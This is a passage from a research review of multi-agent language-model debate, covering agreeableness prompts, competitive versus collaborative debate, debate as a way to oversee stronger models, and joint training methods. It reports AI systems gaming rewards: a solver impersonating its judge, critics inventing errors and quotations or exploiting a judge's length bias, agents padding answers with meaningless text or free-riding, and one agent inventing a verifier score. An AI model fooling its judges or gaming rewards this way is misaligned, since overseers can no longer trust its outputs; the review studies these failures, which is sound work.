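Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, seem to have found the opposite. They told GPT-3.5 agents "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varied X from 0 to 100. On 376 questions from US medical licensing exams, adjusting X improved Multi-Persona (the system with an "angel" and a "devil") by about 15% and Du and colleagues' procedure by about 5%, but hardly affected ChatEval. On a larger set of medical questions, setting X to 90 moved Multi-Persona from the worst of the systems to the best, ahead of methods that use no debate.

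Much of Multi-Persona's gain probably came from weakening an instruction that lowered its accuracy. The devil has to contradict the angel even when the angel is right, and the original system's final answers were less accurate than the first agent's opening ones. Telling the devil to agree 90% of the time cancels most of that instruction. The result therefore shows that forced disagreement can reduce accuracy, which is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that agents should not give way too quickly.

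The 5% gain for Du and colleagues' own procedure is harder to reconcile with their finding, because its agents are not told to disagree. The type of question may explain the discrepancy, since an agent that does not remember a medical fact has no reasoning steps to check and may do better to follow its peers.

Smit and colleagues also found a case where disagreement helped. They used 50 arithmetic questions designed so that the intuitive answer is wrong, and offered two possible answers to each. If the angel picks the wrong answer, a devil that contradicts it must pick the right one, even if it uses no judgement. The best level of agreement therefore depends on how often the other agent is right. It also depends on the model, since the setting that worked for GPT-3.5 carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B.

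### Which agent should hold firm

Experiments that give every agent the same instruction can't show whether some agents should be more stubborn than others. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first, and tried them in different combinations. Debates among peers went worst when all the agents were highly agreeable, and best when peacemakers and troublemakers worked together. The prompts partly explain the first result, because they told the most agreeable agents to keep the peace even if that made their answers less accurate. The second result is more informative because it suggests that a debate needs agents willing to change their answers as well as agents willing to disagree.

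Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied how a debate changes with when its strongest model speaks. Each debate had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, which spoke in turn for four rounds. They tested ten combinations of models on four benchmarks. When the stronger model spoke last, it had less influence and the group was less accurate than when it spoke first.

Xu and colleagues then kept the stronger model last and changed how agreeable one side was. Influence shifted towards the less agreeable side. Accuracy improved most when they made only the stronger model less agreeable. So it helped when the agent that was more often right resisted persuasion and the others stayed open to it. Instructing every agent to cooperate more would work against this.

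A new prompt may change only the tone of a debate, as it mostly did in the opinion debates Qian studied. When one agent was told to oppose its partner, the share of the partner's replies that strongly agreed fell from 50.0% to 6.3%. But the probability the partner assigned to its chosen option fell by only 2.5 percentage points for one model and 3.9 for the other.

### Three kinds of debate on the same task

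The fullest comparison of cooperative and competitive instructions is in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, where Yongqiang Chen and colleagues tested the three kinds of debate that their theory ranks. The task was to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained an error. There were 140 responses of each of three types:

- maths word problems that GPT-4 had written to a list of requirements
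- GPT-4's verdicts on whether evidence supported a claim
- GPT-4's verdicts on whether a factual question had an answer

In the competitive version, two debaters defend opposite verdicts and try to convince a judge. The collaborative version keeps the opposite verdicts and the judge, but the prompt asks the debaters to look for the truth together, add evidence the other has missed and accept each other's valid points. The consensus version follows Du and colleagues' procedure.

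Chen and colleagues scored each method by F2. This combines precision, the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, with recall, the share of errors that the method flags:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The researchers considered a missed error worse than a false alarm, so they used F2, which gives recall more weight than precision. The table shows average F2 over ten runs. In setups with a judge, the first model in each pair also acts as the judge.

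| Debaters | Collaborative | Consensus | Competitive | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 77.3 |

Collaborative debate beat consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points and competitive debate by 12 to 37 points across all four rows. It did not always beat the better model working alone. GPT-4o-mini did worse when paired with Mistral-Small, which scored only 62.4 by itself, than it did alone, but Llama improved when paired with Mistral-Small.

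Extra computation does not seem to explain the gains. Collaborative debate also beat a single model that answered repeatedly using a similar number of tokens, and a 28-call vote between the two models. But it did not help when both debaters were the same model. In a single run, two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored about 80.9 with the collaborative instructions, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2.

The advantage was less consistent on other tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B debated grade-school maths with 16 calls, collaboration scored 90.6%, against 90.8% for Qwen alone. On 30 harder competition maths problems, the models solved six when collaborating, while Qwen alone solved four. When competing, the models solved five of the 30 with four calls but only one with more calls. Their accuracy on grade-school maths when competing also fell, from 88.4% with four calls to 47.4% with eight.

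### What the F2 scores leave out

About 62% of the GPT-4 responses contained an error, so a method that flagged every response would have perfect recall and an F2 of about 89, higher than any debate in the table above. A method can therefore raise its F2 by flagging more responses, even if it gets no better at telling which ones contain errors.

The published scores for two of the three tasks, the word problems and the questions about answerability, are enough to calculate how many responses each method flagged. The next table shows these counts for one run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The two tasks together have 280 responses, 174 of which contain errors.

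| Method | Responses flagged | Errors found | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 280 | 174 | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 236 | 153 | 62.9% |
| Competitive debate | 128 | 88 | 55.0% |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 247 | 160 | 63.9% |
| Collaborative debate | 255 | 165 | 64.6% |

Collaborative debate produced two more correct verdicts out of 280 than consensus-seeking debate. Both were only slightly more accurate than flagging every response. Competitive debate was clearly less accurate, but by less than ten points, whereas its average F2 in the same run was 30 points below collaborative debate's. Its main problem was that the judge cleared too many faulty responses.

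Chen and colleagues attribute this to debaters who misstated the requirements or made overconfident claims. The procedure may also have contributed, because models in the competitive version debated every response, while those in the collaborative version stopped if they agreed at the start. When both models had correctly identified an error, the competitive version required one of them to argue that there was none. Competition scored higher when Chen and colleagues let the models stop early there too, but still lower than collaboration for every pair of models.

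### The cooperative goal or the checks?

Besides asking for cooperation, the collaborative prompt makes debaters quote the requirements, and a program checks that each quotation is exact. Debaters must also state their confidence, name one way their own argument might fail, and acknowledge their opponent's strongest correct point. These rules might also make a competitive debater more useful.

Chen and colleagues removed three of these features one after another, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and GPT-4o-mini as the other debater:

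| Version | F2 |
|---|---|
| Full collaborative debate | 86.2 |
| Without quote-checking | 86.2 |
| Also without stated confidence | 86.0 |
| Also without self-auditing | 85.6 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 85.5 |
| Competitive debate | 80.2 |

They conclude that the main advantage comes from the collaborative set-up, because even the stripped-down version far outperformed its rivals. But the scores they quote for those rivals, 57.3 for competition and 75.4 for consensus, do not match their main results for the same models and judge, shown in this table. On the table's figures, the stripped-down version keeps 5.4 points of the full version's 6.0-point lead over competition, but only 0.1 of its 0.7-point lead over consensus. These are single runs, and scores varied by about a point and a half between runs in the ten-run experiment, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

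Giving debaters a cooperative goal therefore probably matters when the alternative is telling them to win, but there is little sign that it improves on an ordinary exchange of answers between peers. A cleaner test would change only the debaters' stated goal and keep the judge, the checks and the early-stopping rule the same.

In these experiments, one prompt led the released models to make misleading claims, and another led the same models to make more of the supported ones. The models must already have been able to collaborate, as the critique of off-the-shelf debate says. But whether they did so depended on the prompt, so following instructions may be a more basic requirement for debate than being cooperative.

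### Why opponents might still reveal the truth

In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who may know much less than they do. Training rewards whichever system wins, and the method does not rely on goodwill. It is meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided.

Suppose one debater supports a wrong answer with a twenty-step calculation that the judge has no time to check in full. The opponent only has to point to the false step. If the first debater defends that step with another argument, the opponent can attack the weakest part of the defence, and so on until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check. A debater with a correct answer and sound reasoning has no false step for the opponent to expose. If this works, honesty is the best way to win, and neither debater has to care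 about the truth or about the other debater.

Debate can work without the debaters' goodwill only if opponents reliably find flaws and judges reliably recognise them. But a debater might construct an argument so complicated that nobody can locate the mistake, or learn to exploit a judge's preference for long and confident answers.

### Judged debate between untrained models

Early tests with language models gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a passage that the judge couldn't read. Debate led to better verdicts than "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the benefit evidently came from debaters giving the judge evidence from the passage. Zachary Kenton and colleagues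 then tried maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains.

Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps in this second situation. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two.

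Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. This is good evidence that skill matters, though five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of the models' general ability. It is weaker evidence about debate between opponents, because the critic could agree with the proposer and nobody trained it to win.

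In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 were assigned to defend a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. Human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate therefore helped the judges even though one debater had been told to defend a falsehood, which is hardly good collaboration. Their final accuracy was still only a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

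Language models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the drop. Both models judged the same debaters under the same incentives, so the outcome depended on the judge.

### Training debaters to win

Winning or losing has no consequences for models that are only prompted to compete. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded debaters according to a judge's votes. They used reinforcement learning to train a single model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two roles. Alice solves a maths problem, and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker model, which stays fixed throughout training, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives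 0.25.

For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob, again using the judge's verdict as the reward. Alice soon learned to fool the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task.

With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these tricks. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but staying near the peak matters because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

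Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but by late in training he rarely did. Sometimes he found real gaps in the reasoning, and sometimes he quibbled about the wording of the problem. The reward produced this behaviour whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against Alice.

Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice did so early in training, but later stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, because that was the easier way to win. Alice's peak accuracy was similar to its peak with ordinary instructions.

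In another experiment, Bob's prompt told him to mislead a weakened judge. He invented errors, the judge often accepted them as real, and training never corrected this. Alice still improved about as much as usual, possibly because false accusations can lower the rewards for all her answers while correct answers still receive more than wrong ones. In a hypothetical case where the judge accepts 60% of her correct solutions and 30% of her wrong ones, a correct solution receives twice as much reward on average.

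The reward removed most of Bob's cooperative behaviour, yet training with debate still worked better than training without a critic. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that debate needs models with a collaborative disposition.

This result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism. In early experiments without a cap, Bob wrote more and more, exploited the judge's bias towards long answers and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues capped his criticism at 50 to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, fooling the judge is probably the default result. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which used the same kind of training to teach Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve easier maths problems. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to make spurious objections that the judge accepted.

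It is also unclear how much training the critic helps. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* is motivated by the concern that models may become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Its experiments imitated training by generating several attempts and choosing among them. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy in these experiments, but optimising the critic added little. A reasonably able critic may provide most of the benefit even without being trained to win.

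### What takes the place of goodwill

A good collaborator points out mistakes, avoids false claims, admits when its partner is right and keeps to the point. A debate between opponents has to get these things by other means, or do without them:

| What a collaborator would do | What produces it between opponents |
|---|---|
| Give its best answer | A correct answer is easier to defend |
| Point out a partner's mistakes | The critic earns more when the solver loses |
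| Avoid false claims | The judge checks them, or the other side rebuts them |
| Keep criticism short and relevant | A word limit with a penalty |
| Admit that a partner is right | Nothing, so the judge has to discount objections to correct answers |

Rebuttals helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words. Bob then bluffed constantly, inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

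Even less depends on the debaters or the judge when a program can test a claim. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic has to name a check that it predicts another model's output will fail, such as a test case for code. An outside validator runs the check, and the critic earns a reward only if the output fails.

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. Kenton and colleagues tried to close it by rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or refuting her. Bob was slow to learn this, although in a separate test he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. Even when the critic is honest and has sound judgement, debate also needs a judge that can recognise a good argument.

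### Why competition failed in one study and helped in another

Competition between debaters worked poorly in Chen and colleagues' experiments and well in Kenton and colleagues', but the two studies used it for different purposes.

Chen and colleagues used debate to answer a question, so each time a debater fooled the judge, the debate produced a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a solver. They explain in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that they keep only Alice's first response after deployment. A misleading criticism therefore matters only if it teaches Alice something wrong, and occasional bad verdicts can average out over many problems.

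Chen and colleagues assigned the debaters opposite verdicts, so one of them always had to defend a false verdict. Alice could choose her own answer, and being right was usually the easiest way to win. Her setup is close to the original argument for debate, in which honesty has to be a winning strategy. Her problems were also mathematical, so a judge could check definite steps, whereas some of the errors in GPT-4's responses depended on facts the judge might not know.

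Finally, the studies compared competition with different alternatives. Chen and colleagues used a capable model working alone and more cooperative forms of debate. Kenton and colleagues used a solver that had learned to trick its judge. They did not train a cooperative critic under otherwise equal conditions, so their study does not show that a competitive critic works better than a cooperative one.

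Together the two studies considerably narrow the claim that debate needs cooperative models. Debate can work when the debaters are trying only to win, at least as a way of training a solver on maths. But all of these competitive debates had a judge that tried to reach the right verdict and had nothing to gain from either side. In the peer debates of Du and colleagues, the agents are the only judges, so rewarding them for winning would leave the debate without an impartial judge.

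## Experiments that train models together to collaborate

Training models on the outcome of their joint discussions usually makes those discussions more accurate. This supports the improvement claim, but less strongly than the headline scores alone would. Some of the gain comes from better first answers, and in one study the agents could read a scoring model's assessment of every answer. In the nearest thing to a fair comparison, a model trained alone gained almost as much from debate as models trained for it. None of these studies removes a model's cooperative disposition, so none tests whether debate needs one.

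### How ACC-Collab trains an actor and a critic

Estornell and colleagues use two copies of a model, an actor that answers the question and a critic that comments on the answer. The actor then answers again, given the comment and its previous answer. After five rounds, the actor's latest answer is the team's answer.

Crediting the right remarks is hard because a comment in the second round may only help in the fifth. Estornell and colleagues score each reply by the chance that the discussion will end with the right answer if it continues from that point. They estimate this chance by running the next round several times and counting how often the actor is right.

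Training also needs pairs of better and worse replies. A weak model rarely produces a good reply to a hard question by luck, so Estornell and colleagues steer the discussion. At each point they generate one reply with the normal prompt, one with the right answer added to the prompt, and one with a wrong answer added.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the normal reply leads to the right answer in 40% of continuations and the reply steered towards the right answer does so in 80%. If that 40-point difference exceeds a set threshold, the steered reply becomes the preferred reply in the pair and the normal reply the rejected one. A reply steered towards a wrong answer can be the rejected one if it leads to the right answer sufficiently less often than the normal reply. Estornell and colleagues discard cases where steering makes little difference.

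They then apply direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a reward model, to make the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They train the critic first, keeping the actor fixed, and then train the actor to make the best use of the new critic.

This procedure credits any comment that makes a right answer more likely, whether the comment is a sound argument, a bluff or just the answer itself. It does not label replies as cooperative.

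### Gains from training the pair

The table compares untrained debate, using Du and colleagues' procedure, with a trained actor and critic. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly after five rounds. BBH is a set of varied reasoning problems, and SciQ and ARC are multiple-choice tests.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 81.1 → 88.7 | 79.8 → 87.7 | 75.9 → 84.0 |
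| MMLU | 63.5 → 64.4 | 56.2 → 61.0 | 57.8 → 51.0 |
| BBH | 51.4 → 59.3 | 46.2 → 51.9 | 44.9 → 51.3 |
| SciQ | 92.3 → 95.2 | 85.6 → 90.2 | 90.3 → 91.8 |
| ARC | 87.4 → 88.1 | 82.3 → 84.3 | 84.3 → 85.2 |

The trained pair did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and the average gain across all 15 was 3.7 points. The exception was Gemma on MMLU, where the trained pair scored almost seven points lower. Training the actor seems to have caused most of that loss, since a trained actor with an untrained critic scored 51.9%, while a trained critic with an untrained actor scored 56.6%.

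Repeating the whole training cycle helped in nine cases and hurt in six. On BBH, it raised Mistral's score from 51.9% to 60.1% but lowered Gemma's from 51.3% to 47.5%. Estornell and colleagues set aside some questions to check whether further training was doing harm.

In these comparisons, the untrained models debated as peers, while the trained ones worked as actor and critic. The accuracy tables don't include an untrained actor with an untrained critic, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the actor and critic roles rather than the training.

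Task practice explains more of the gain for some models than for others. On BoolQ, ordinary fine-tuning barely helped Llama-3, but it raised the score of Mistral's debates from 79.8% to 84.0%, more than half of the improvement that ACC-Collab achieved. On MMLU, a Llama-3 model fine-tuned on data from debates scored 65.4%, slightly more than the collaborative pair. Ordinary fine-tuning also trains models by imitation rather than on pairs of good and bad replies, so a closer control would apply preference training to answers that the model gave alone.

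### Which of the two agents matters more

The trained actor is probably more accurate in the first round because its training is as much practice at answering questions as at discussion. The steered replies come from prompts that reveal the answer, and the actor learns to write such replies without the hint. Training and test questions also come from the same benchmarks, so the practice carries over easily.

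The training improved the discussion as well as the first answers. Estornell and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose between the first round and the last. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the pairs trained for two cycles improved the most for all three models, even though their higher starting accuracy left them fewer errors to correct.

They also paired each trained agent with an untrained partner. These are the results on BoolQ, in percent:

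| Team | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained peer debate | 81.1 | 79.8 | 75.9 |
| Trained critic, untrained actor | 83.4 | 84.3 | 77.4 |
| Trained actor, untrained critic | 86.7 | 87.3 | 83.9 |
| Both trained | 88.7 | 87.7 | 84.0 |

Across all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, a trained actor with an untrained critic beat debate between untrained agents by an average of 3.1 points. Training the critic as well added only half a point. If the gain came mainly from the two agents learning to work together, pairing the trained actor with an untrained critic should have reduced it more.

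Untrained actors paired with the trained critic beat untrained debate by an average of 2.3 points. This is better evidence of a useful discussion skill because the actors had no training. But the critic had practised on the benchmark, so it might have helped mostly by knowing more answers.

### Critics that agree too readily

Estornell and colleagues found that untrained critics were "too agreeable" to change the actor's mind. In six of the published examples, the actor gives a wrong answer and the untrained critic calls it correct or mostly correct, then adds a supporting detail.

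One question concerns a psychology experiment on people who went through a severe initiation to join a group. The actor answers that they liked the group less. The untrained critic agrees and adds that such initiations create "a sense of exclusion and pain". The trained critic argues for the right answer, that they liked it more, because a shared ordeal can strengthen a person's attachment to a group.

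Training did not consistently improve the critic's reasoning. In another example, about when the hurricane season starts, the trained critic supports its objection with a mostly irrelevant fact about when storms peak. The method would reward this objection if it moved the actor towards the right answer. GPT-4o judged the reasoning in discussions that ended with the correct answer. It rated Llama-3's trained pair higher than its untrained pair on BoolQ (89.4% against 79.4%) but lower on BBH (57.5% against 61.0%).

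All the examples show the critic responding to a wrong answer, so a critic that objected to everything would look equally good in them. The higher team scores suggest that the trained critics did more good than harm, but Estornell and colleagues don't report how often the critics persuaded an actor to abandon a right answer.

The results support the improvement claim, though much of the improvement was in the answering. They also complicate the critique that motivated the study, because the off-the-shelf critics were supportive, polite and willing to take part, but did not readily disagree. If debate relies on habits from earlier training, agreeableness is evidently not the habit it needs.

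### How MAPoRL rewards a discussion

Park and colleagues stay closer to the original form of debate, in which the agents are peers. Their training method, MAPoRL, uses reinforcement learning instead of prepared pairs of replies.

The reward comes from a verifier, a separate model that estimates the probability that an answer is right. To train it for maths, Park and colleagues collected 20 right and 20 wrong solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. The verifier could then tell right solutions from wrong ones 91% of the time. They trained the debaters on different problems.

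An agent's reward depends partly on the answers that follow its own. In the "influence-aware" version, with all turns weighted equally, the reward for an answer is the average of the verifier's score for that answer and the mean score of all the agents' answers in each later turn. Suppose an agent's answer in the second of three turns scores 0.2, but the group's answers in the third turn average 0.8. The agent's reward is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5. If its answer had scored 0.4 but hadn't helped the others improve, and the third-turn average had been 0.4, its reward would have been only 0.4.

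The experiments may not have used this version. The appendix on training settings mentions a "cumulative" reward, which counts an agent's own later answers but not its partners'. Under that rule, an agent would earn nothing directly for helping others. Under either version, an agent in the last turn earns only the score for its own answer.

The learning algorithm is a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation. After the agents hold a discussion, it compares each agent's reward with the reward a second network predicted. It then raises the probability of text that received more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of text that received less. The updates are small, and a penalty discourages the agents from moving far from the original model. Both agents learn at once, so each has to adapt to a partner whose behaviour is also changing.

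Rewarding agents for good discussion does not reliably produce it unless somebody monitors what they do. The agents earned reward without reasoning. Some gave very short answers, repeated strings of words, or added stray text after the final answer. On language tasks, they met a minimum length by writing meaningless text. Park and colleagues added penalties for these behaviors.

### What improved after MAPoRL training

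The main experiment trained two copies of Phi-3 (3.4 billion parameters) to debate for three turns, and tested them in groups of three. Training covered only the second and third turns, so the trained and untrained groups started from the same first answers. This removes one of the main doubts about ACC-Collab.

Training also barely improved the agents' accuracy when they answered alone. On maths, it stayed close to 61%. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it was 45.1% before training, 45.8% for the version trained for the second turn, and 45.3% for the version trained for the third.

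Their improvement in discussion also carried over to a task they hadn't practised. The table shows the percentage of majority answers that were right after each turn.

| Training and test | Group | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on language inference, tested on maths | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| | Trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Trained on maths, tested on language inference | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
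| | Trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

On maths, the trained group finished eight points ahead of the untrained group. It gained 4.3 points over the first vote, while the untrained group lost 3.7. On language inference, the trained group gained 2.5 points. This result is less certain because, with 1,200 test questions, each language inference score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

One published discussion illustrates how the agents improved. A flag has 76 stars, arranged in three rows of eight, two rows of six and some rows of five, and the agents must find how many rows have five. At first Phi-3 miscounts the longer rows and answers 10. Its partner, Qwen2.5, correctly counts 36 stars in the longer rows but then introduces some rows of seven that aren't in the problem.

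The trained Phi-3 keeps its partner's 36, ignores the imaginary rows and divides the remaining 40 stars by five to get the correct answer, 8. The untrained Phi-3 copies the imaginary rows and answers 24. A collaborative disposition and good judgement should lead a model to use the sound part of a flawed answer, as the trained Phi-3 does here, but Park and colleagues chose this example, so it may not be typical.

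### Reading the verifier's scores

After the first turn, the prompt shows each agent the verifier's score for its own answer and for every other agent's, which is help that ordinary debaters don't get. The prompt also states that each score is the probability that the answer is right and that the scores are "generally quite reliable".

An agent could therefore improve without weighing any arguments. If one answer scores 0.9 and the others 0.1, it can copy the high-scoring answer, and if every answer scores badly, it can start again. Relying on the verifier's scores would be a good strategy, because the verifier judged 91% of maths solutions correctly, while Phi-3 alone solved about 61% of the problems.

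The untrained agents apparently received the scores too, but made poor use of them. In one transcript, an untrained agent invents a verifier score of 0.932 for its own wrong answer. Training may therefore have taught the agents to take the scores into account. This would explain why accuracy without discussion stayed flat, since that test provided no scores. It would also explain the transfer between tasks, since a high score means the same thing in maths as in language inference.

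Park and colleagues published two discussions, including the flag example. In both, all the first answers were wrong, so the trained agents did more than copy a highly rated answer. But the low scores could still have prompted them to think again. Two simple controls would show how much the scores contributed. One would hide the scores from the agents, and the other would choose the highest-rated first answer without any debate.

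The study also doesn't compare MAPoRL with reinforcement learning that trains a model alone on the same questions. Park and colleagues argue that training a single agent is not enough, but their evidence comes from simulations of their simplified game rather than from language models. The experiments show that MAPoRL improves on untrained debate, but they give only moderate support to the idea that practising with others caused the improvement. The results also fit the skill claim, because the agents may have learned to judge answers better with the verifier's help.

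### Rewarding agents for changing their minds well

In a further experiment, Park and colleagues added bonuses and penalties for how agents revise. The size of each depends on whether the other agents' majority was right at the time:

| Agent's revision | Majority was right | Majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | +α₁ | +α₀ |
| Right to wrong | −α₁ | −α₀ |

A large α₁ encourages an agent to listen to a majority that is right, while a large α₀ encourages it to resist one that is wrong. Two similar parameters, β₁ and β₀, reward an agent when the majority improves after it speaks. β₁ applies if the agent's own answer was right, and β₀ applies if that answer was wrong but perhaps contained something useful.

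In the published results, the Δ₀ and Δ₁ column labels are swapped, judging by the definitions beneath them, and a subtraction error makes one baseline value 0.0661 instead of 0.0681. The next table gives the recalculated difference, in percentage points, between the share of responses that changed from wrong to right and the share that changed from right to wrong.

| Incentive | Majority was right | Majority was wrong |
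|---|---|---|
| None | 17.57 | 6.81 |
| α₁ = 2 | 19.24 | 7.38 |
| α₀ = 2 | 17.72 | 6.78 |

Rewarding agents for siding with a correct majority helped a little, mainly by making them less likely to abandon a right answer that the majority shared. Such changes fell from 5.29% of responses to 2.70%. Changes from a wrong answer to the majority's right one became slightly rarer. Correcting a subtraction error removes the small benefit that Park and colleagues report for α₀.

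The labels for β₀ and β₁ also look swapped, and one entry in that table is an obvious misprint. With the labels switched, both incentives appear to help, but by less than a third of a percentage point. All these effects are small and reported without margins of error. They suggest that directly rewarding cooperative revision adds little when agents are already rewarded for accurate answers.

### Learning by imitating good discussions

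Off-the-shelf models may lack good examples of collaboration, so Park and colleagues tested whether showing them some would be enough. They generated 12,800 discussions among untrained agents, kept those that reached the right answer in the right format, and fine-tuned the model to imitate the 1,280 that the verifier rated highest.

After imitation training, accuracy on maths was 57.8% in the second turn, 11.1 points lower than without training, and 52.5% in the third, 11.4 points lower. Different sampling settings gave the same pattern. Park and colleagues conclude that imitation may need far more data, or may be a poor way to teach collaboration.

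The choice of discussions may be part of the cause. In many discussions that end with the right answer, the agents were right from the start and only had to repeat themselves. A model trained to imitate these discussions gets many examples of agreement and few of correction.

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, had more success with imitation, using only 500 problems. They trained some copies of a model to write first answers and others to act as critics that read those answers and write better ones. Each copy learned from its own past responses. The critics trained on a chosen mixture of examples in which the agent had started wrong and ended right and examples in which it had been right throughout, so they could learn when to change an answer and when to keep it.

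The method uses the majority's answer at the end of a debate in place of an answer key, so it also teaches the agents any mistakes that most of them share. Accuracy on competition maths still rose over five rounds of fine-tuning, from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral. A single model that learned from debates in the same way stopped improving after one round and then got worse.

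Park and colleagues' version therefore probably did not fail for lack of data, although the two studies used different problems and procedures. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute their gains to diversity, because separate copies keep different ways of solving a problem while a single copy settles into a few. If they are right, their study supports the improvement claim for a reason that has little to do with cooperation.

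### When joint training makes an agent lazy

A shared reward can also teach one agent to leave the work to the other. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in ReMA, an earlier training method. In ReMA, one agent plans, the other carries out the reasoning, and both earn the same reward if the final answer is right.

Before joint training, both agents contributed substantially, as measured by how much hiding one agent's message would change the next message. After training, hiding the reasoning agent's messages made little difference. The reasoning agent often sent blank replies or summarised the plan, and the planner did nearly all the work. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Prompting the agents not to give trivial replies raised it to 75.6%.

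*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies the usual kind of free-riding, in which agents avoid effort because it is burdensome. It finds that standard joint training consistently produces free-riders, which then fail with new partners. The proposed remedy is to train each agent to prepare for a partner that behaves somewhat worse than expected. An agent that contributes nothing does badly if its partner also stops working, so it learns to do its share.

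In ReMA, however, much of the problem came from a detail of the training formula, which divided the credit for a discussion by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn discussion both succeeded, each turn got half of the credit in the shorter one and a quarter in the longer one. Training therefore favoured whatever shortened the discussion, and empty replies were an effective way to do that.

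Zhang and colleagues removed the division. They also gave extra credit to messages that influenced what came next, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, rewarding it when this made a correct final answer more likely. The table gives average percentage accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, reinforcement learning alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
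| Untrained planner and reasoner | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Pair trained with the corrected method | 58.4 | 62.5 |

ReMA still outperformed the untrained pair on average, but a single model trained alone beat it. The corrected method beat both. This is some of the best evidence for the improvement claim because the comparison includes a model trained alone. But it doesn't test collaboration alone, since the ability to restart could also help a single model.

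The original critique says current systems assume that models will contribute to a joint task without special training. The untrained pair of released models did contribute, but together they were less accurate than a single model trained alone, so their tendency to contribute was not enough for them to collaborate well. Badly designed training then made the models less likely to contribute.

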